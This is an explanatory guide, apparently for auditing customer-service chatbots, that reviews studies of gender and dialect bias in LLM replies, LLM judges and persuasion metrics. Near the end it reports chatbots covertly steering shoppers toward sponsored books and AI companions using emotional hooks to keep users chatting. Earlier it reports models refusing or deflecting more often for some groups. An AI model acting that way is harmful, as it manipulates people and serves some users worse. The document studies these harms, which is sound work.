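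To measure harmful stereotypes, Eloundou and colleagues showed GPT-4o two replies to the same message, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without saying which was which. They asked it whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. As with the late-fee replies, chance alone produces some mismatched pairs, about equally often in each direction. They therefore took the rate of harmful stereotypes and subtracted the rate of reverse stereotypes, in which the woman got the reply that a stereotype would assign to the man.

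The ECE prompt shows why this works. ChatGPT suggested education projects rather than engineering ones to Ashley about half the time and to Anthony about 5% of the time. If we randomly paired a reply to Ashley with a reply to Anthony, about 47.5% of pairs (0.5 × 0.95) would match the stereotype and 2.5% (0.5 × 0.05) would reverse it. The net rate is 45%, which equals the difference between 50% and 5%.

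In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. It was higher in open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% in every task. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were about twice as high when the name was in memory as when it was in the profile. ChatGPT's software told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain part of this difference.

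A low rate of stereotypes would not reassure a lender, because a judge may not see refusing a waiver to a customer named Washington as a stereotype. For customer messages, asking the judge which reply is more favorable to the customer works better. The auditor can subtract the reverse cases in the same way.

The last measure was a list of differences, harmful or not, which the researchers compiled in four steps:

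1. GPT-4o read seven messages at a time, each with a pair of replies, and suggested recurring differences in at most six words each.
2. It merged duplicates and turned the suggestions into questions, such as "Which response uses simpler language?"
3. It answered every question for every pair of replies.
4. The researchers kept the differences that were statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

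GPT-4o judged the reply to a woman's name to be simpler in 52.1% of pairs of GPT-4o mini replies, where 50% would mean no difference. Replies to men's names were slightly more likely to include extra context. No difference between Black-sounding and white-sounding names was statistically significant. These gaps are tiny, and Eloundou and colleagues present the list as a demonstration of the method because human raters often disagreed with GPT-4o about such features. Still, the four steps give an auditor with no idea what to look for an easy way to find candidate differences that people can then check.

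The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, on tasks where they had already found bias. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common in the finished models. Since later training can change bias this much, a company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer chats should audit the version it will use.

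### Checking the judge against people

The results above depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments. To check those judgments, Eloundou and colleagues showed people about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison, with 40 people rating each pair. For each gender or racial comparison, half the raters came from each of the two groups being compared. They answered nearly the same question as GPT-4o, and the researchers correlated GPT-4o's ratings with the average human rating. The researchers later tested other models as judges on the same pairs.

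| Stereotypes about | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Asian people | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black people | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic people | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed strongly with the human raters' on gender but less on race, so the study's low rates of racial stereotypes are less trustworthy than its low rates of gender stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more sensitive than the raters or had information they lacked. Many raters also lived in Britain, South Africa or Nigeria, where American stereotypes about Hispanic people may be less well known. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's ratings agreed much better with the same people's answers. The correlation of 0.34 is also imprecise because it is based on only about 50 pairs, and the true value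 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.6.

Even the high figure for gender may overstate how well GPT-4o agrees with human raters. The researchers deliberately chose pairs from across the whole range of ratings, including extreme cases, which are easier to agree on than the slight differences that make up most real samples. Some of the disagreements were large. In one pair, the user had asked for a short biography of a book lover, and the replies were nearly the same except that one used "her" and the other "his". GPT-4o rated the pair 0.94 for harmful stereotyping on a scale from −1 to 1, while the human average was 0.10.

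An LLM judge can fail badly if nobody checks it against human ratings. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on 1,941 chatbot replies to online shoppers. Three people had rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. With short instructions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.54 on toxicity, partly because it reversed the scale and gave polite replies the marks meant for hostile ones. Its score rose to 0.64 with the longer guidelines that the human raters had used.

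Longer instructions did not reliably help with bias or personalization. Training on 9,615 human-rated replies worked better. After this training, the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely on all three qualities than GPT-5.6 Terra did with the short instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra is a much newer commercial model than GPT-4o. However, a judge trained to imitate people will also learn to miss the problems they miss, which could include condescension toward older customers.

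### How a judge's own bias can enter

A model used as a judge may itself treat the groups differently. When Eloundou and colleagues first told GPT-4o which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often contradicted itself by doing the same when they swapped the two labels. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups from the model. They also showed it every pair in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever reply comes first.

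A judge may also prefer certain styles. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges on answers with added features such as padding, an emotional tone, irrelevant references to authorities or factual errors. The judges mostly marked these answers down. GPT-5.1 lowered its average score from 9.20 to 3.38 out of 10 for factual errors, but only slightly for padding. The exact drops are hard to interpret because the researchers had kept only altered answers that a judge based on GPT-4o initially scored 9 or higher, yet GPT-4o gave some kinds of these answers an average of about 4 in the main test.

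A judge's bias toward a style distorts the result of a matched-pair audit only if one group gets replies in that style more often than the other. If the chatbot writes longer replies to Walsh, a judge that scores longer replies higher will overstate her advantage, and one that penalizes padding may hide it. Reporting reply lengths next to the judge's scores would help the auditor spot this.

The judge usually needs to see the customer's request as well as the reply, and the request may contain the identity cue. If one borrower writes in AAVE, a judge biased against the dialect may rate a curt reply to her as appropriate. The auditor can avoid this by removing the name from the request and showing the judge the same standard English version with both replies.

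## Measuring tone and quality of help

Once an auditor knows that replies to two groups differ, she needs easily interpreted scores to show which group, if either, is worse off. She can score tone, which is how a message sounds, separately from quality of help, which is whether the message answers the question correctly and brings the customer closer to what they wanted.

### Scoring tone

| Feature | What to count or rate | How the score can mislead |
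|---|---|---|
| Formality | The share of nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions, compared with verbs, pronouns and adverbs | A list of account details scores as formal whatever its tone |
| Warmth | People's ratings, for example from 1 to 5 | Friendly remarks can take the place of help |
| Politeness | Words such as "please", "thank you" and "sorry" | Refusals often contain more apologies than approvals do |
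| Condescension | Ratings by people from the customer's group | Raters from different groups may apply different standards |
| Reading level | Length of sentences and words | The formula ignores meaning |
| Length | Number of words | Extra words may be padding |

A longer message isn't always more helpful, though length seems the safest of these measures because a computer can count it exactly. For example, "Done, we've waived the fee" is a better message than three paragraphs of apology. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), a study of models that answer spoken questions, used length because people often see very short replies as low-effort.

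Warmth is harder to interpret. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, had models complete a sentence about anarchism in Algeria for users who described themselves as sales executives. When the user also said he was Black, the reply ended by offering to elaborate and wishing him luck with his sales work. The replies to the white and Singaporean users had no such ending. This single example doesn't establish a pattern. Some raters would call the extra lines warm and others patronizing, so an auditor should ask about warmth and condescension separately.

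Software that scores emotion or quality can itself be biased against a dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that SpanEmo, an emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of texts with few features of African American Vernacular English and 60% of texts with many. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models, which score replies while a language model is being trained, were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on African American Language than on mainstream English. As with an LLM judge, these errors can enter an audit if the software reads the customer's request as well as the reply.

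### A readability formula and two replies

The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, is the best-known measure of reading level:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most writing falls between 0 and 100. Here are two replies that both waive the $30 fee:

| Reply | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Score |
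|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have removed your late fee. You can also change your due date so that it falls just after payday." | 20 | 2 | 24 | 95.2 |
| "We have approved your request for a waiver of the late fee. Adjusting your payment date may prevent additional fees." | 20 | 2 | 30 | 69.8 |

For the first reply, the calculation is 206.835 − 1.015 × 10 − 84.6 × 1.2 = 95.2. The second reply has the same number of words and sentences, so its six extra syllables account for the whole 25-point gap.

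The easier reply is also more useful because it tells the borrower that she can move her due date and when to move it to, so a lower reading level is not a sign of worse service. The score also doesn't reflect the decision. If the first reply began "We have not removed your late fee", it would score 95.5, slightly higher than before.

Scores for short messages can also change a lot when a single word changes. Replacing "additional" with "more" raises the second reply's score from 69.8 to 82.5, so an auditor should average the score over many replies.

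### Ratings by people who speak the dialect

No formula can detect condescension, so someone has to read the replies. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal letters, text messages and social media posts by native speakers of ten varieties of English. Other native speakers of the same variety then rated the replies on nine five-point scales. Both models are long out of date, but the study is still a useful guide to what such ratings can reveal.

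Speakers rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight less prestigious varieties, which included AAVE, Indian English and Irish English, worse on several scales than its replies to standard American and British English. On average, they rated them 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message. But replies to AAVE were not more stereotyping, and most varieties got replies of similar warmth. Speakers of the less prestigious varieties also rated their replies about 10% more respectful. Averaging all nine scales into one tone score would have made some of these differences cancel out.

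The researchers also told the models to match the writer's style, as a company might. This made GPT-3.5's replies contain more stereotyping and show less understanding of the message. GPT-4's imitations were warmer and showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but speakers rated them 18% higher for stereotyping. One speaker of Singaporean English called an exaggerated imitation "slightly cringeworthy".

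The gaps are hard to attribute to dialect alone because the study did not use matched requests. The Irish writers' letters and the Americans' Reddit posts were about different things. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently. A lender could avoid both problems by having each rater score replies to the AAVE and standard English versions of the same request, without telling the rater which reply went with which version.

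### Scoring quality of help

A system causes a quality-of-service harm when it works less well for some people than for others. This can happen without a rude word, so an auditor has to check the content of the reply:

- **Correctness:** Do the fee, the dates and the policy in the reply match the lender's records?
- **Completeness:** Does the reply contain everything on a checklist written in advance, such as the decision, the reason and how to move the due date?
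- **Understanding:** Does the reply answer the question that the customer asked?
- **Refusal or deflection:** Does the chatbot decline to help, or put off helping by asking for something it doesn't need?

These scores can mislead too. A reply can get full marks on a checklist even if it doesn't state the decision until its last line, and asking the customer a question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request.

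### The Rufus audit

The most direct evidence on a deployed customer service chatbot comes from *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025). The researchers tested Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app. They took questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, and used a program called Multi-VALUE to rewrite each one in AAVE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. The program applies grammatical rules based on linguists' records of how often each dialect uses each grammatical feature.

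Since few people type perfectly, the researchers made three further versions of every question. The first was all in lowercase, the second also had no punctuation, and the third added typos such as doubled or swapped letters. This produced 720 prompts, or 30 for each combination of dialect and typing style. They entered the prompts in the app by hand, clearing the chat history each time. Rufus consistently gave the same reply to a repeated prompt, so they entered each one once.

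They scored each reply for two faults. A reply counted as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information. It counted as incorrect if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page.

Replies to Indian and Singaporean English expressed uncertainty significantly more often than replies to standard English. Replies to those two dialects and to AAVE were also incorrect significantly more often. The comparison for Chicano English is weak because Multi-VALUE left many questions unchanged when converting them to that dialect.

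Rufus failed far more often when product questions left out a form of "to be", as speakers of AAVE and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When questions included the verb, Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). When otherwise identical questions omitted it, Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases (69%), searching for other products instead of answering. The 36 prompts are variations on a smaller set of questions, so they are not fully independent, but a gap of more than 60 points is too large to dismiss for that reason. Amazon could try to fix this by training Rufus on questions without the verb.

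Rufus gave unsure and incorrect replies most often to dialect questions with typos. In one reply, it took "Olde TVs", a misspelling of "OLED TVs", to mean televisions with a vintage look. Among the questions with typos, Harvey and colleagues report a significant gap in correctness only between Singaporean and standard English, but with 30 questions per group, the audit could easily have missed a moderate gap. A company that tests its chatbot only on text without typos will probably underestimate how often the chatbot fails dialect speakers.

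The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt they found online, which let them test many more questions automatically. The copy matched Rufus more than 90% of the time on whether a reply was sure or unsure, but high agreement is easy to reach if both chatbots are usually sure. The copy also had no access to product pages, so the researchers could not test whether its answers were correct. An outside auditor without automated access to a lender's chatbot would face the same trade-off between testing more questions and testing the real chatbot.

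Rufus answers customers on a company's behalf, so these results apply to customer messages better than most. However, they cover product questions, not refunds or fees. Harvey and colleagues also caution that machine-generated prompts show bias against text in a dialect, which is not quite the same as bias against the people who speak it. Amazon may have changed Rufus since the audit.

### Real customers and longer conversations

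Dialect speakers also got worse results in a study that used no rewritten text. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants asked a GPT-4o agent to carry out retail tasks such as returning an item or changing an order. The agent succeeded if it left the order database in exactly the right state and gave participants all the information they had been told to ask for. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of AAVE. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

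Most of the gap was in the agent's actions. With AAVE speakers, it took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as which item to return, in 39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for standard English speakers. It left out information or got it wrong about equally often, in 15.5% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 16.2% with standard English speakers. An auditor who only read the messages would have missed most of this difference, so a lender should also check the account after each conversation.

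The study doesn't establish that the agent misunderstood AAVE. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human participants and traced 62.2% of the failures to the participant and 24.5% to the agent. They did not break these figures down by dialect, so some of the gap between dialects may come from how participants followed the instructions, or from the agent failing to ask when a request was ambiguous.

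### Refusals that don't look like refusals

A search for phrases such as "I cannot" will miss most cases in which a chatbot avoids a request. Haq and Saldías gave models the beginnings of sentences from Wikipedia and asked for a one-sentence response. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the task 1,743 times: 38 were outright refusals, and 1,705 were deflections, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

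The number of deflections depended on how the prompt conveyed the user's identity. Out of 2,219 prompts, Gemma deflected 630 when the user said he was a Black man and a sales executive. It deflected 116 when the instruction was in AAVE, 95 when it was in standard English with no personal details, and 16 when it was in Singaporean English.

Haq and Saldías describe the low numbers as a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect slips past a model's safety training. For AAVE, their figures suggest instead that the large drop came from removing the personal statement, because Gemma deflected slightly more often with AAVE than with plain standard English. Saying "Black" instead of "White" in that statement still raised the rate of refusal or deflection by 7.5 percentage points. The second model, Qwen, never refused.

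Asking for the full prompt may be reasonable when the user has supplied only half a sentence. A borrower's request for a waiver is complete, so deflection rates at a lender could be very different. The lender should still count deflections, because borrowers may give up if the chatbot asks them twice for details it already has.

### Wording associated with women

Van Koevering and Field provide the most detailed measurements of how the style of a request changes the tone of the reply. They tested woman-associated and direct versions of the same workplace requests on GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model, all of which are several generations old.

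The table gives GPT-4's averages. The first three rows come from the part of the experiment that added sign-off names, averaged here over men's and women's names.

| Measure | Emails: woman-associated wording | Emails: direct wording | Job applications: woman-associated wording | Job applications: direct wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| US school grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
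| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |

The differences are consistent but small. The two styles differ by less than half a school grade, which few readers would notice in a single email. The researchers also used GPT-4 as an LLM judge to rate which of two writers seemed more competent. It rated 67 of 103 usable comparisons as ties, favored the writer of the text for the direct request in 25, and favored the other writer in 11. This check covered only GPT-4's own writing and included no emails.

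There were several exceptions. Word count differed only for GPT-4's emails, which were shorter but had a more varied vocabulary when the request used wording associated with women. Mistral's job applications barely differed. Few measures differed for resignation letters, but the study had only 27 requests for them, so it could have missed effects as large as those for emails.

The rewriting may explain part of the result. Raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests preserved the original task, but they rated the woman-associated versions less realistic than the direct ones, at an average of 3.35 out of 5 compared with 4.33. Some rewrites also changed what the user was asking for. One student wanted help writing an email to a professor about a grade, but the woman-associated version asked for guidance on how to write it. An example in the paper shows another possible cause. After a request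 beginning "Let's compose an email together", the model wrote a few chatty sentences before the draft, which would make the whole reply score as plainer and less formal.

Plainer text could hurt a job applicant who sends it to an employer, but it may well help a customer reading about a late fee. A lender should therefore not assume that a reply written at a lower grade level is a worse reply.

### Mirroring the customer or judging her

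A chatbot may mirror a customer's style, writing plainly because she did. It may instead infer from her style that she is, for example, less educated or less reliable, and adjust its reply accordingly. Both can produce replies at the same reading level, but such an inference is more likely to also affect how well the chatbot helps her and what concessions it offers.

Van Koevering and Field argue that mirroring cannot fully explain their results. They used each style feature of a request to predict the same feature of GPT-4's reply. The request explained at most 34% of the variation between replies in complexity, and at most 8% in formality, politeness or confidence.

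GPT-4's replies to the two styles of request didn't differ in politeness, even though the woman-associated requests had 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers. This is good evidence that GPT-4 doesn't copy everything. The percentages are weaker evidence, because most of the variation between replies comes from the different tasks, and the question is what causes the much smaller gap between the two styles. The requests differed by about 15 points in formality, and GPT-4's emails by about 3. If each extra point of formality in a request added 0.2 points to the reply, mirroring would account for the whole gap while explaining little of the overall variation.

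Models mirror dialect much less. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's replies retained 78% of the distinctive features of standard American English but only 3% of those of AAVE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six newer open models favored standard English continuations even when the text began in AAVE. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favored "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". However, a chatbot that doesn't copy AAVE's grammar may still copy its informality.

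An auditor can separate these explanations by changing the test:

1. **Add an informal version in standard English.** If "hey, can u drop the late fee" gets the same plain reply as the AAVE request, informality is enough to explain the tone.
2. **Fix the style of the reply.** The auditor can instruct the chatbot to answer everyone in the lender's usual style. This should shrink a gap that comes from mirroring. If one group still hears less often about moving the due date, mirroring is a poor explanation.
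3. **Check whether the chatbot understood.** Before comparing the replies, the auditor can ask the model to restate each request. "This jacket machine washable?" looks like a product search, so Rufus may have failed because it misread the question, with no judgment about the shopper.

Some researchers look for the judgment directly in the model's word probabilities. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 statements in several varieties of English and asked what kind of tenant, neighbor or roommate the speaker would be. They recorded the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady". Negative adjectives were about 17% more likely on average after African American Vernacular English than after standard English, and positive ones were less likely. The models associated fewer negative adjectives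 with Nigerian Standard English, a formal variety, than with standard American English.

In Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), Orji overstates the case by saying that any difference "has to come from the dialect and nothing else" because the versions mean the same thing. The AAVE statements are tweets from a collection that Harvey and colleagues had already examined. The crowdworkers who translated those tweets into standard English also corrected punctuation, removed emoticons and often took out swear words. In more than 10% of pairs, the AAVE tweet contained more swearing than its translation, which could make any speaker seem a worse tenant.

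The effects were also small. As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statements with trivial ones, such as that the person likes red or likes blue. The dialect statements shifted the probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as the trivial ones did. Abdullah and Orji put more weight on the finding that AAVE raised the probability of particular words, such as "shady" and "unstable", across different models. They acknowledge that biased probabilities often fail to predict biased behavior. A lender with access to its model's probabilities could test the connection by checking whether requests that make "unreliable" more likely also get less complete replies.

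## Measuring persuasive pressure

A message can push a customer hard while sounding pleasant. Sentiment software, which scores how positive or negative a text is, would rate "We'd love to keep you, so grab this great deal tonight!" well above "We're sorry to hear that. Your plan has ended." The scores wouldn't show that only the first message pushes the customer to act.

### The Persuasion Bias Index

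Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, proposed an index that scores pressure from wording. It adds up three parts:

- Agency: A = (H − L) ÷ (H + L)
- Certainty: M = (C − G) ÷ (C + G)
- Imperatives: I = 0.1 × N

H is the number of high-agency verbs, which present someone as active and in control, and L is the number of low-agency verbs, which don't. Both sets of verbs come from a published word list. C is the number of certainty markers such as "will" and "must", G is the number of hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and N is the number of commands. A and M each range from −1 to 1. A higher total means a more forceful message.

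Suppose a phone company's chatbot answers two customers who ask to cancel:

| Message | H | L | C | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay with us and protect your discount. You will save $10 a month, and you will beat the price that new customers may need to pay." | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Tell us what you need. A smaller plan could save you money, or perhaps you might want a short break. Your number will stay the same." | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

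These counts assume that the list classes "protect", "save" and "beat" as high-agency verbs and "need" and "want" as low-agency ones, and omits the other verbs. For the first message, A = (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, M = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33 and I = 0.2, for a total of 1.03. For the second, A = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33, M = (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5 and I = 0.1, for a total of −0.73. Most readers would probably rank the two messages in the same order.

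### Where the index goes wrong

The index is unstable in short messages. Deleting "may" from the first message removes its only hedge, which raises M to 1 and the total from 1.03 to 1.70. Deleting the last sentence of the second message lowers its total to −1.23, although that sentence only reassures the customer that she can keep her number.

If a message contains no verbs from the list, H + L is zero and the agency score A is undefined. Islam could score agency in 298 of 440 messages by GPT-4o, 241 by Mistral Large and 70 by Llama 3.3. The published averages are correct only if the remaining messages were given an agency score of zero, so for Llama the index mostly measures certainty.

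Islam also chose the weights. Agency and certainty have equal weight to avoid favoring either, and the number of commands is multiplied by 0.1 so that commands do not dominate. A single "will" in a message without hedges therefore counts as much as ten commands.

Some of the counts are wrong. In Islam's own examples, the software counted "trips" in "fishing trips" and "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" as high-agency verbs. It also counted "can" as a hedge, so "Together, we can power progress" got the lowest possible certainty score, even though the phrase is meant to rouse the reader.

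The bigger problem for a company is that the index doesn't measure deadlines, threats or false scarcity. "Your discount ends at midnight" contains no command, certainty marker or hedge. The index also doesn't account for whose action is certain. It scores "We will waive your late fee" as more forceful than "We might waive your late fee", although the first is better news for the borrower and applies no more pressure.

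Islam checked whether the index was just measuring sentiment. Its correlation with the output of VADER, a common sentiment tool, was at most 0.13 for any of the three models. This is good evidence that the two measure different things, but it doesn't show that the index measures pressure. Nobody compared the index with readers' ratings of pressure.

### Climate messages for men and women

Islam applied the index to messages about energy. Each prompt asked a model for about 50 words encouraging a group, such as women aged 65 and over, to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The first set of prompts gave only the group's age and gender and produced 48 messages, 16 from each model. The second set added a US region and a theme such as patriotism or health, and produced 440 messages per model. The table shows averages for the second set.

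| Model | Certainty: women | Certainty: men | Commands: women | Commands: men | Index: women | Index: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 2.17 | 2.10 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models wrote with significantly more certainty to men. GPT-4o and Llama also scored significantly higher on the overall index when writing to men, but Mistral did not. Women received slightly more commands from every model, and for Mistral that difference was significant. If Islam had multiplied the number of commands by 0.5 instead of 0.1, Mistral's index would have been higher for women, reversing the small gap. So these results support a claim about certainty better than a claim that men got more pressure overall.

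Even the certainty gap could be an artifact of how the index treats the word "can". If the models wrote "together, we can" more often to women, the index would count the phrase as hedging when it is only a friendlier way of urging. Recomputing certainty without "can" would show whether this explains the gap.

The results for age differed between models. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest when writing to people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral when writing to people over 65. Islam concludes that messages to younger people tend to be more assertive, but the index scores don't support this, since Llama's average was lowest for 18- to 24-year-olds. A company can't assume that an age gap found in one model will have the same direction in another.

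Islam also reports that adding a region and a theme to the prompts made the gaps larger. That would matter to companies, whose prompts contain a lot of context, but the evidence is thin. Islam didn't compute the index for the 48 messages without context because there were too few of them, so the comparison relies on word choice, which Islam analyzed differently in the two sets. For the messages without context, Islam compared how often whole categories of words appeared, and for those with context, mainly the individual words most typical of each group. A fair test would use the same measure on equally large sets.

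### Nineteen categories of persuasive language

Word counts can't tell a threat from a compliment. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, used an LLM judge to compare texts on 19 categories instead:

| Dimension | Categories | Higher in texts for women | Higher in texts for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of appeal | Logic, credibility, emotion | Emotion | Logic |
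| Principle of influence | Reciprocity, commitment, liking, authority, scarcity, social proof | Liking | |
| Orientation | Agentic (achievement, independence), communal (care, relationships) | Communal | Agentic |
| Goal | Getting something done, relationship, identity | Relationship | Getting something done |
| Tone | Direct, polite, formal, playful, affectionate | Polite, affectionate | Direct |

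The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the recipient's gender. In one pair, the user wanted to persuade a coworker to trade lunch shifts, and the coworker was female in one version and male in the other. There were 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. Thirteen models answered in two or three sentences. GPT-4o then scored each pair of answers from −3 to 3 in every category, where a positive score meant that the first text had more of the quality.

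GPT-4o scored every pair in both orders. The pair's final score is (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2, where *a* is the score with the woman's text first and *b* is the score with the man's text first. If GPT-4o rates the woman's text slightly warmer in both orders, it gives 1 and then −1, and the final score is 1. If it gives 1 to whichever text comes first, the final score is 0.

For each category *j*, Pauli and colleagues averaged the final scores over all *n* pairs:

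D_j = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) ÷ n

Here ε is the final score of one pair. A positive D_j means that texts for women had more of the quality. They tested each D_j with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pairs by the size of their difference and checks whether the positive and negative differences balance. At their 5% threshold, about one of the 19 categories would pass by chance for each model even if gender made no difference. But the models consistently used communal, emotional language for women and direct, agentic language for men, and chance would not produce the same pattern across models.

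For example, when a user wanted a friend to donate to charity, Llama 3.3's message to a woman praised her "generosity and compassion", while its message to a man said that donating would be "a powerful way" to make an impact. Both messages press for a donation, but the one to the woman does so through an emotional appeal. An auditor who used only Islam's index could record less pressure on women because the index doesn't count emotional appeals.

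The pattern held when Pauli and colleagues replaced gendered words with neutral ones before judging, and when they used a different model as the judge. Human raters also saw it on average, but they agreed poorly on individual pairs, with Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0.09. Newer models did not reliably treat men and women more alike. For example, GPT-5 differentiated more between them in personal messages than GPT-4.1 did.

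Parts of the design probably enlarged the gaps. The researchers introduced each model as "a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups", which encourages it to tailor its messages. They also told the judge to avoid scores of zero where possible. This shouldn't push the scores in a consistent direction, because arbitrary choices cancel out in D_j. But to compare whole models, the researchers added up the absolute sizes of the 19 averages, where noise can't cancel, so part of each model's total would appear even if gender had no effect.

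Several models refused many of the requests for political arguments, and their refusal rates varied with the intended reader. GPT-5 refused 84.7% of requests for arguments aimed at women and 69.3% of those aimed at men. Pauli and colleagues sensibly left such models out of their analysis of the arguments. But a customer who gets no answer has also been treated differently, so an auditor should count refusals before comparing style.

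In both studies, the prompt stated the recipient's group. This is a realistic test of a marketing team that asks for "a renewal offer for women over 65", or of a chatbot whose customer profiles list sex and age. It reveals much less about a chatbot that receives only a name, since Weeber and colleagues found that names changed models' answers far less often than explicit statements did. The texts were also about politics or personal favors, with none from a company trying to collect or sell something, and neither study measured what readers did.

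### Whether pressure changes what people do

The style of a message does not always affect what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot asked people to give to charity in a more or less emotional style. The style changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they reported, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

Persuasive pressure can work very well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a large catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page listed those books first, and 26.8% did when a chatbot put them first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them, 61.2%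 did, and fewer than one in four noticed any steering.

Salvi and colleagues also found that the strongest predictor of success was adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing them in flat, minimal language, and then connecting a book to the reader's stated tastes. Superlatives did not predict success, perhaps because the chatbot used them for nearly every sponsored book. These are associations, since the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, but they show why hedges should not be counted as a lack of pressure. Saying "This one might feel slow" about another book is a hedge, and it steers the customer toward the book the seller wants to promote.

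Counting commands, hedges and certainty markers can also miss the pressure in retention messages. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a neutral farewell, they sent 0.23 further messages on average. They sent 3.60 after the reply "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," which has no command, hedge or certainty marker. A needier reply that begged the user not to leave contains a command, but people sent only 0.93 messages after it.

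Message counts overstate the effect, because some people stayed only to object. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they were leaving. Cancelling a contract also takes more than saying goodbye, and people may respond differently to a phone company than to an AI companion.

These experiments show that pressure can change behavior, but whether tailoring it to a customer's group adds to the effect is much less certain. Salvi and colleagues' main analysis compares models and types of promotion, not groups of customers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that used personalization. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that personalization made political conversations a little more persuasive, but far less so than using a larger model or training the model to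 persuade.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) provides the closest evidence with real money. Participants in two experiments read six short charity appeals and could donate some or all of a ten-cent bonus. The appeals, written by people or GPT-4.5, were aimed either at readers in general or at a particular combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity. Appeals written for the reader's own group did better than general ones in one experiment but not in the other, where appeals written for a different group did worse.

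If the second result also holds for customers, a company whose model guesses a customer's group wrongly may lose by tailoring its messages. But Caffier and colleagues changed all four traits together, so the effect could come only from politics or religion, not gender or age. Ten cents is also a very small stake compared with a debt or a yearly contract.

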